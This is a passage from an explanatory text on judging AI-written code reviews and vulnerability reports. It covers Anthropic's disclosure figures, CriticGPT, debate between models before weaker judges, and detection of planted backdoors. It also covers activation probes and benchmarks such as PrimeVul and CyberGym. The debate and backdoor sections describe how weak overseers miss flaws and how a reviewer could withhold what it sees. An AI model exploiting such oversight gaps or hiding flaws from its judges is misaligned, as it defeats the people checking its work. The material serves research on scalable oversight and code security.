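By November, Anthropic could compare the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and they matched in 88 percent of cases. The model rated 169 findings too high and 56 too low. Its Critical ratings were the least reliable, and the firms agreed with only 170 of 302. Overall agreement looks much better than in May, but the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Since Anthropic reports severe flaws first, findings that the firms downgraded are probably underrepresented.

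Maintainers also choose different standards, so the same bug could be a high-severity vulnerability in one project and an ordinary bug in another. Mozilla gives a high severity rating to most memory errors that AddressSanitizer detects, without testing whether an attacker could exploit them. This avoids dismissing a dangerous flaw by mistake and leaves more time to find and fix others. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. The maintainers of curl prefer to be strict, because every confirmed vulnerability requires a public advisory and creates work for everyone who has to respond to it.

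### Reporting and fixing

Even a confirmed and correctly rated flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. By May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found this suspicious and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers have before Anthropic publishes the details, some fixes appear without any announcement, and maintainers already had too much to do. The 90-day period can't be the whole explanation, because by November, more than five months later, the number of fixes had risen only to 629. Even if all of these were for flaws reported by May, they would cover fewer than 40 percent of those flaws. Some of those reports were duplicates and some fixes are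 probably missing from the count, but a large share of the flaws presumably remained open.

Anthropic keeps the full details of each finding secret at first and publishes a digital fingerprint that anyone can later check them against. This makes it hard to alter a finding after the fact, but it doesn't show that the finding is real. Until the details come out, outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic and the firms it engaged.

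Stenberg's account supports the third reason. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were also better than ever, which made them harder to dismiss. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw appeared and, if it is a vulnerability, write an advisory. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week before the increase, and he wrote about the backlog's "mental toll".

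In October 2026, curl began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, acknowledges that this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws. Stenberg also advises anyone who reports a flaw to begin with a few human-written sentences explaining the problem and the harm it does. A reporter who can't write them doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. The report should also include a reproducer, a script that triggers the problem, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one.

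Mozilla coped better with a similar surge of reports about Firefox. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also ran the search itself, so it could choose which code to examine and could remove duplicates before they reached its engineers. Few open-source projects have that many people. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

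In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project, and generally to accept their view of severity. But the policy also shortens the disclosure deadlines. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, with a possible two-week extension.

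Models can write fixes as well as reports. Stenberg found that some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but that people more often had to work out the fix themselves. The witness provides a first test of any patch, since it should no longer work afterwards. Passing that test isn't enough, though. A patch to `read_note` that refused slot 10 and nothing else would stop the original request, but slot 11 would still return customer 4's second note, and slot −1 would return customer 2's last one. The property-based test from the previous section would expose slot 11 but not slot −1, because it tries only slots from 0 to 99. A proper fix restores the rule itself:

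```python
if not 0 <= slot < SLOTS:
    raise IndexError("no such slot")
```

### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed flaws

Because each report takes so much work, maintainers may want a reviewer that reports less. After finding that only five of OSS Scanner's 45 reports were vulnerabilities, all of them minor, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part. Yet if curl had stopped reading the scanner's reports earlier, it would have missed what Stenberg called one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the same service in September 2026. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, although only under conditions very hard to meet in practice. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

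OpenAI faced the same choice when it built the code reviewer it described in December 2025, and it accepted lower recall so that engineers would trust the reports. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, so it ends up catching no flaws.

Engineers seem to take this reviewer seriously. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. The reviewer also commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change, compared with 53 percent of comments on code written by people.

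These percentages are useful evidence that the comments are worth reading, but they don't measure precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial, or make an unnecessary change because that is quicker than arguing.

The drawback of such tuning is harder to see, because it consists of real flaws that the reviewer suspected but didn't report. Suppose a reviewer has 100 suspicions, of which 40 are each 80 percent likely to be right and 60 are each 20 percent likely. If it reports only the first group, the judge can expect 32 real flaws and eight false alarms, a precision of 80 percent. But about 12 real flaws go unreported, more than a quarter of the real flaws it suspected. Reporting everything would give the judge all 44 real flaws, along with 56 false alarms.

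Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole project and could run code than when it had only the proposed change. Any given reviewer will still catch more problems but raise more false alarms if it reports findings it is less sure of. Developers can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems, everything it suspects, or something in between.

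OpenAI uses a more sensitive setting for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training. A false alarm there doesn't interrupt anyone, so Trębacz and colleagues give priority to catching as many mistakes as possible. A judge about to give unfamiliar code access to valuable data also has good reason to ask for the full list of suspicions, provided someone has time to check them.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known problems the reviewer could find with different amounts of computation. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems, though its performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only problems that people had already identified, so it can't measure how many flaws both the reviewer and the people missed.

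## Judging a critique one cannot fully follow

A strong reviewer can't always attach a witness to its report, because the flaw may appear only on hardware it doesn't have, or its operators may not let it run the program. The judge then receives only an argument that certain lines behave in a way that could cause harm. Unless the judge can follow every step and so check the argument directly, they must decide how far to trust a model that reads code better than they do but sometimes invents bugs.

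### Training a critic with planted bugs

OpenAI studied this problem with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example of its output. A function was supposed to refuse access to any file outside the folder `/safedir`, but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass. It gave no example of such a path, but a reader can easily supply one, since `/safedir2/notes.txt` also begins with `/safedir`.

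Many criticisms are harder to check than that, which makes it difficult to train a critic. If the people who rate its critiques can't tell whether an obscure objection is right, they may reward it for sounding right. OpenAI's solution was to have contractors plant the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and adds a subtle bug.
2. The contractor writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in code review.
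3. They run an existing critic on the program, and aim for a bug that it misses in at least one of three attempts.
4. They rank several critiques of the altered program, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
5. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trains the critic to score well with it.

Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

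McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with human contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons. The contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries. Reviewers with more expertise might well have beaten the models.

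However, the models invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims.

Some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. These teams of a person and the model caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people working without the model. This is encouraging for a weak judge, because people who would have missed many of the bugs on their own could still filter out some of the bad criticisms.

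Later evidence is less encouraging about serious bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found didn't increase. The reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident.

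A convincing explanation isn't a reliable sign of a correct critique. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often, or justify a wrong verdict with persuasive reasons that don't reflect how it reached the verdict.

### Consultancy and debate

If one model's argument can mislead a judge, a second model might help by arguing back. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer to a weaker judge. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposite answers. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

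*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these arrangements on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Gemini Pro 1.5 did the arguing, and the judges included weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy was easy to beat, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

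In another version, the consultant argued for the answer it had chosen itself. The judge was about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge recognised wrong answers much more often but also rejected a few more right ones.

For code, the more useful comparison is between debate and a judge working alone. Debate clearly beat the lone judge when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but it helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A judge of code is usually in the second situation, because they can see every line but lack the skill to understand them all.

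### When a critic helped the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. In the debates, another copy, the critic, read the solution and was free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment compared four formats:

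- **Opening-only consultancy:** the judge sees the problem and the solution.
- **Consultancy:** the judge also sees the proposer's speeches in defence of the solution.
- **Opening-only debate:** the judge sees the solution and the critic's first statement.
- **Debate:** the judge also sees later speeches by both sides.

The code tasks were 976 problems from programming competitions, and hidden tests determined whether a solution was correct. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a grid of coloured squares.

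Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are correct and a judge accepts them all. The judge is right 74 percent of the time but has caught none of the 26 wrong programs. To calculate macro-F1, one first computes an F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

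For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of rejected programs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong programs that the judge rejects. Precision and recall for "correct" work the same way with accepted programs. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so the macro-F1 is about 0.43. A judge who accepts 66 of the correct programs and rejects 18 of the wrong ones gets 0.89 and 0.69, for a macro-F1 of 0.79. Accuracy rises only from 74 to 84 percent.

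The table gives the macro-F1 scores from the same researchers' later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

| Debater and judge | Task | Opening-only consultancy | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
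| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 on the first three pairings (a point is 0.01) and made no clear difference on the other two. A commenter objected that macro-F1 can be higher for a judge whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even if those verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would account for only about one point of the gain on the first pairing. Accuracy was also 8 to 11 points higher with debate on the first three pairings.

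On the first pairing, debate did better than consultancy almost entirely because the judge accepted fewer wrong programs. The judge wrongly accepted a program in 16.0 percent of all cases with consultancy and 8.7 percent with debate, while wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5 percent. Roughly 26 percent of the programs were wrong, so the judge accepted about three-fifths of the wrong programs with consultancy and a third with debate. This is a large improvement, but a third is still far too many when the judge is deciding whether code may run.

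### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held on the three pairings where debate helped and failed on the other two.

The critic had to be better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On the first pairing, the critic's own verdicts work out to a macro-F1 of about 0.86, against 0.66 for a judge who saw only the solution. On the smaller Qwen pairing the critic's lead was less than one point, and on gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge. The critic was the stronger problem-solver in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough.

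The judge also had to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues had another model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judges had checked in 78 to 100 percent of these verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67 to 82 percent without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less with a critic.

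### An objection the judge checked

One competition problem gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A tree here is like a family tree that starts from a single ancestor, and a node's subtree is the node itself plus all its descendants. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No". The proposer's program made that decision with this test:

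```python
if s < n or s > n * (n + 1) // 2:
    print("No")
```

The first part of the test is too weak. The smallest possible sum comes from a star, in which every other node is a child of the first. The first node's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have size 1, so the sum is 2*n* − 1. With *n* = 3 the minimum is 5, so *s* = 3 is impossible. But 3 isn't less than 3, so the program tries to build the tree anyway.

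Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum for a star, the judge derived the minimum itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program, which passed only four of ten hidden tests.

The critic had reduced a question about the whole program to one that a person could answer on paper. A tree with three nodes can only be the star or a chain, and their sums are 5 and 6. A judge who can't follow the rest of the program can still confirm that 3 is impossible.

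### An objection the judge ignored

The gpt-oss judge received an equally simple objection and got it wrong. For this problem, the correct answer when *n* = 0 is 1. The core of the proposer's program was:

```python
m = 1
while m < n:
    m <<= 1    # double m
print(4 * m)
```

When *n* is 0, the loop never runs, *m* stays at 1 and the program prints 4. The critic correctly objected that the program fails at *n* = 0, although it gave the output as 0. The judge responded with a table of checks that listed a special case printing 1 for *n* = 0, but the program had no such case. The judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

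The objection gave a specific input to test, *n* = 0. Running those lines once with that input would have shown whether it was right, but the judge treated the objection as one side of an argument.

Running the code also protects against false objections. The critics objected to correct solutions in 3 to 11 percent of code cases and less than 2 percent of logic cases. In one code case, the critic traced the program by hand but missed a line that updated a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

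### Checking or copying?

The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. On the three successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own score, as one would expect if they mostly copied its verdicts. In the later write-up, Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping". On the first pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder problems, which may explain part of that drop. The measurements of checking also came from a model that read the transcripts, and no human checked its ratings.

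A further test supports the same conclusion. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with the larger Qwen model. Given only the solution, the larger judge scored 0.801 and the smaller one 0.661. When the judges also saw the critic's first statement, their scores were almost identical, at 0.847 and 0.846. A judge who copies a good critic will do well on average but will also copy the critic's mistakes.

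Instructing the judge to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The original instructions were to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence and demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program. When the researchers removed these instructions from the first pairing, the judge's consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, which cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points. The instructions seem to have led the judge to invent counterexamples. It rejected one correct program on the grounds that a line would corrupt a list when a variable was −1, although the previous line ruled out that value. But removing the same instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse.

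### Why more argument didn't help

On the three successful pairings, debate with rebuttals scored about the same as debate with only the critic's first statement, and the judge gave the same verdict in both formats in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is probably because the first statement already contained the useful objection, so the proposer's reply and the critic's answer seldom gave the judge anything new to check. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of argument and three.

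In 988 cases, rebuttals led the weakest judge to switch 104 verdicts from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject, but its error rate barely changed.

A second consultant could not replace a critic either. When two models each wrote and defended their own solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did significantly worse. The judge needed an independent check of the solution, which another confident defence didn't provide.

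This makes the useful part of debate fairly cheap. On the first pairing, a judgment with only the critic's first statement cost about two cents, compared with six for the full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful for training models, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers later added mathematics problems, and debate then beat consultancy on five of eight pairings. With gpt-oss, one of the new successes, the judge's score rose from 0.682 under consultancy to 0.746 under debate. But the judge had scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without any arguments, so the critic only undid the harm done by letting the proposer defend itself.

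### Puzzles and security reviews

Competition problems are much easier to judge than most software. The programs are short, each problem specifies the correct output exactly, and hidden tests settle any disagreement. In a security review, the judge may not know all the rules the program should obey, and the flaw may depend on several files. CriticGPT's evaluation was similarly limited because it used short pieces of code and the critic couldn't explore a larger project.

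Nobody in the debate experiment tried to hide a flaw either. The proposer tried to write a correct program, and the instructions called the exchange a collaborative review. A reviewer with other aims could withhold what it sees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human judges in earlier consultancy experiments erred because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence.

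The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a sample of the intended task with known answers before relying on it, to see whether it beats the judge alone and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Such a test should also check the judge's reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most experiments score only the verdict, so a judge gets full credit for rejecting flawed work even when the error it cites doesn't exist. In code review, a judge that rejects `read_note` because of an imagined fault in the check for negative customer numbers can lead the programmer to rewrite that check and leave the slot number unlimited. Recchia and colleagues' collection includes 1,266 expert-checked arguments for and against Python programs. Some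 reach the right verdict but misidentify the error, so researchers can test whether a judge notices.

### Code that is easier to check

Critiques are hard to judge partly because the code is hard to follow, so one proposal is to require the author to write code that a weaker reader can check. Recchia and colleagues describe an early version from 2024, in which researchers trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. The solutions became easier to check but somewhat less accurate.

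Winninger applies the idea to code, with rules that software enforces automatically. An AI system may ignore a written request for clear code, but a tool can refuse to run a program that breaks a rule. One kind of rule makes each function state exactly which values it accepts. For `read_note`, that could look like this:

```python
from typing import Annotated
from pydantic import Field, validate_call

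Slot = Annotated[int, Field(ge=0, le=9)]    # 0 to 9 only

@validate_call    # refuse calls that break the stated types
def read_note(notes: list, customer: int, slot: Slot):
    """Return one of this customer's own notes."""
    ...           # the rest as before
```

A request for slot 10 now fails before the function reads anything. The judge can see the limit without working out how customers' places map to positions in the list, as long as the checking tool works.

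A simple limit on values can't express the rule that `may_open` breaks, that only a locker's own code should open it. Winninger puts rules like this in a comment at the top of the file that contains the function. The program was too long for the small reviewer to handle all at once, so it examined one function at a time and answered a few narrow questions about each:

- Does the function do what its name and description say?
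- Does it accept and return only the values it should?
- Does it change anything that its description doesn't mention?
- Does it obey the rules stated in its file?

Three of the 11 planted backdoors broke rules that applied to the whole program. The reviewer found none of them in the ordinary version of the code and all three in the constrained version. Much of that gain may come from where the rules were written, because the ordinary version kept them in a separate document that the reviewer didn't see while it examined each function. When Winninger gave the reviewer a tool for looking up documentation, it found two of the three in the ordinary version.

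But without the look-up tool, the constraints reduced precision from 100 to 88.9 percent, apparently because the reviewer knew more rules but had no efficient way to check whether a function broke them. In all four set-ups, the reviewer missed the same backdoor, whose fault lay in the meaning of a single function. Stating a rule beside the code doesn't guarantee that the code obeys it. Guaranteeing that would take something like a machine-checked proof. Winninger didn't test whether a strong model writes worse programs when it must follow such strict rules.

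## Measuring what a review misses

Winninger could tell which backdoors the reviewer had missed because Winninger had planted all 11. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real code. A judge can still estimate precision by checking a sample of the reports, but can't calculate recall without knowing how many real flaws there are.

Even in closely studied programs, the known flaws may be a small part of the total. Experts have studied the Linux kernel for decades. Yet in November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single automated run, costing $1.2 million, had validated 948 vulnerabilities that let a user of a Linux machine gain privileges they shouldn't have. A reviewer could have found every publicly listed kernel flaw and still missed these.

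Finding many new flaws doesn't measure recall either, because it's still unclear how many remain. It also doesn't show that one model is better than another, as Epoch AI points out about Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries, some of which earlier models might also have made. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing list of all flaws, and each can mislead in its own way.

### Flaws that someone has already found

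The simplest substitute is a set of flaws that developers have already fixed, as in Anthropic's 21-bug test. This measures recall on flaws that somebody has already found, which are probably easier to find than those still undiscovered.

The score also depends on an accurate record of which code was faulty. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset, showed that this record had been poor for years. Most large datasets came from *commits* (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a security flaw. Their makers labelled the old version of every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable. But programmers often change neighbouring code in the same commit, to tidy it up or keep it consistent with the fix.

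Ding and colleagues examined 50 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of several datasets and took figures for others from an earlier check.

| Dataset | Share of "vulnerable" functions that really were |
|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 24% |
| BigVul | 25% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% |
| DiverseVul | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling rule |
| SVEN (labelled by hand) | 94% |

Only a quarter of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul are actually vulnerable, so a perfect reviewer would seem to have a recall of 25 percent.

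Some datasets also had test functions in their training data. In one, 18.9 percent of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions. Most datasets split their functions at random instead of by date, so a model could be trained on later code and tested on earlier code. PrimeVul removes the copies and splits by date. It accepts a label only if the commit changed a single function or the public record of the vulnerability supports the label. The model StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26 percent on BigVul and 3.09 percent on PrimeVul.

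PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others, so a model that labels every function "not vulnerable" is right 97 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest first setting a limit on false alarms, such as 0.5 percent of the sound functions, and then measuring the share of flaws missed. Over the whole dataset, that limit would allow 1,144 false alarms, while a reviewer that flagged 20 percent of the sound functions would raise 45,760.

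### Flaws that testers plant

Testers who plant flaws in a program can count how many of them a review misses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this on a large scale for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that searched open-source programs and repaired them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 percent.

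The 86 percent figure counts a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a judge who ran just one of them should expect a lower rate. The systems also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, but their recall on such flaws is unknown because nobody knows how many others the programs contained.

The choice of flaws can raise or lower the score. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT aimed for bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, which lowers recall. A tester who only deleted bounds checks would probably measure much higher recall for the same reviewer. BinaryAudit, a benchmark discussed in the next section, uses planted backdoors instead of planted mistakes, and a reviewer's recall on backdoors may differ from its recall on mistakes.

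### The paired test

A reviewer's recall means little unless we also know how often the reviewer flags sound code. PrimeVul introduced a test for this that pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version. The reviewer sees one version at a time and says whether it is vulnerable.

Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 vulnerable functions and also 80 of the 100 repaired ones. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is 50 percent, and its verdict is no help in telling a vulnerable function from a repaired one. A weighted coin that lands on "vulnerable" 80 percent of the time would do as well. On average, the coin would give these results for the 100 pairs:

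- It flags both versions in 64 pairs (0.8 × 0.8).
- It clears both in 4 (0.2 × 0.2).
- It flags only the vulnerable version in 16 (0.8 × 0.2).
- It flags only the repaired version in 16 (0.2 × 0.8).

Subtracting the 16 reversed pairs from the 16 correct ones leaves zero, which indicates no skill. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call this difference the *net score*. It equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of repaired functions flagged, and random flagging scores zero on average at any flag rate.

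They tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C or C++ functions. The table shows four of their results and adds two imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Net score (points) | F1 for "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent coin | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
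| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55.5% | 9.5 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.2 has the best recall of the four models, but Grok 4.3 is more than twice as good at telling the two versions apart. The difference doesn't show in F1, and no model in the table scores noticeably higher on F1 than a reviewer that flags everything. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with how often it got a pair right.

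For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to distinguish from random guessing. Seven models with extra security training scored between −3 and +4 points. Nearly all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than random guessing would. Their verdicts seem to depend mainly on the code the two versions share. For example, a function that copies raw data into memory may look equally dangerous before and after someone adds the missing check.

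These results reflect the difficulty of judging isolated functions more than the limits of a strong reviewer. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Someone who sees only `read_note` can't tell whether another part of the service already refuses slot 10, so the function alone may not contain enough information for the verdict the test requires. A repaired function may also contain a second flaw, and then flagging it is correct. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. The models in the table are also no longer the strongest available.

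Published scores conflict as well. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8 percent of PrimeVul's pairs right, but the seven main models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested on those pairs got 7 to 18 percent. GPT-4.1 is older than most of those seven, so the gap more likely comes from how the researchers ran the test. For example, showing a model both versions together would make the task much easier, because the model would only have to say which is worse. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one other unusually high result, 64 percent, from a system of several agents that first wrote down how the code was supposed to behave. That result fits the earlier evidence that logic bugs are easier to find when the model knows the rule.

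### Reading the model's internal state

A model may register a flaw and still give the wrong verdict. Wiryadi tested five models on pairs of code versions. The models mostly gave both versions the same written answer, and got only 1 to 13 percent of pairs right. Wiryadi also looked inside the models for information about the flaws.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* turns such a list into one score:

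score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub> + *b*

Here the *a*'s are the activations. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to labelled examples so that vulnerable functions tend to score higher than sound ones. Fitting them doesn't change the model. Because a probe only multiplies and adds, it can succeed only if the activations already contain useful information in a fairly simple form.

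Wiryadi trained one probe per model on Python functions with four types of flaw. The main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one in 61 to 67 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

For comparison, Wiryadi asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes" rather than its written answer. This probability was higher for the vulnerable version in 34 to 58 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. Every probe did better than its own model under every prompt, but the lead was statistically clear for only one of the five models when each used its best prompt.

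Cichoń and Dmitruk got more striking results on their pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. Probes on six models ranked 81 to 82 percent of the pairs correctly, while the models' written verdicts were correct for only 50 to 57 percent. But fixes usually add code, and the repaired function was longer in 87.5 percent of the pairs, so always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would have been more accurate than the probes.

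On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe still ranked 78 percent correctly, so the probes detected something besides length. A baseline that only counted the words and symbols in the code ranked 64 percent correctly. On 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the median probe's score fell to 55 percent. The probes seem to have learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as a new check.

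Such a probe might work on `read_note`, whose repair adds a check on the slot number, but it would probably do badly on `may_open`, whose repair deletes the third comparison. Removing a backdoor usually means deleting code, so these results give little reason to expect such probes to find backdoors.

A judge reviewing new code also has only one version, so it can't compare two and needs a score above which to reject the code. With a fixed threshold, Wiryadi's probes classified 72 to 77 percent of functions correctly when the flaws were of the four types used in training. For other types, Wiryadi measured only whether the probe ranked two versions in the right order. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured only ranking in all their tests. Wiryadi leaves setting a reliable threshold to future work. Probes also need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't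 provide.

### From single functions to whole projects

*CyberGym* (2025) moved the test from isolated functions to entire projects. It contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In the usual version, an AI agent receives a written description of a flaw and the project's source code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

The top scores rose from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent in 15 months. The table draws on *CyberGym*; depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*; 江's (2026) *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*; Gibson's (2026) *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*; and 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*.

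| Date | Leading system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Best agents at launch | about 20% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Mid-August 2026 | Sangfor AI | 93.1% |
| Late August 2026 | TrendAI | 97% |
| 11 September 2026 | Ant Group | 98.5% |

The models account for only part of this rise. 江 reports that a team at Fudan University reached 91.2 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open model, spending less than 5,000 yuan on all 1,507 tasks. The software that Fudan had built around the model improved on DeepSeek's own result by 14.5 percent.

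The agent is given a description of the flaw, so its task is closer to producing a witness than to finding a vulnerability, and the 98.5 percent should not be read as recall. For `read_note`, the agent would be told that a customer can read other customers' notes and would only have to supply a request that does so, such as slot 10. depthfirst, a security company, says that some of the remaining failures are caused by the benchmark itself, for example when a description doesn't match the patch, and that the difference between 90 and 95 percent is hard to interpret.

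In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them the description of the flaw. The agents received a whole project, typically with more than 600,000 lines of code, and had to find a flaw, trigger a crash and write a patch that left the project's own tests passing. The researchers then checked whether the patch also stopped the crash caused by the flaw already recorded for that project. Each agent had 90 minutes and, except in the last row of the table, a $10 budget.

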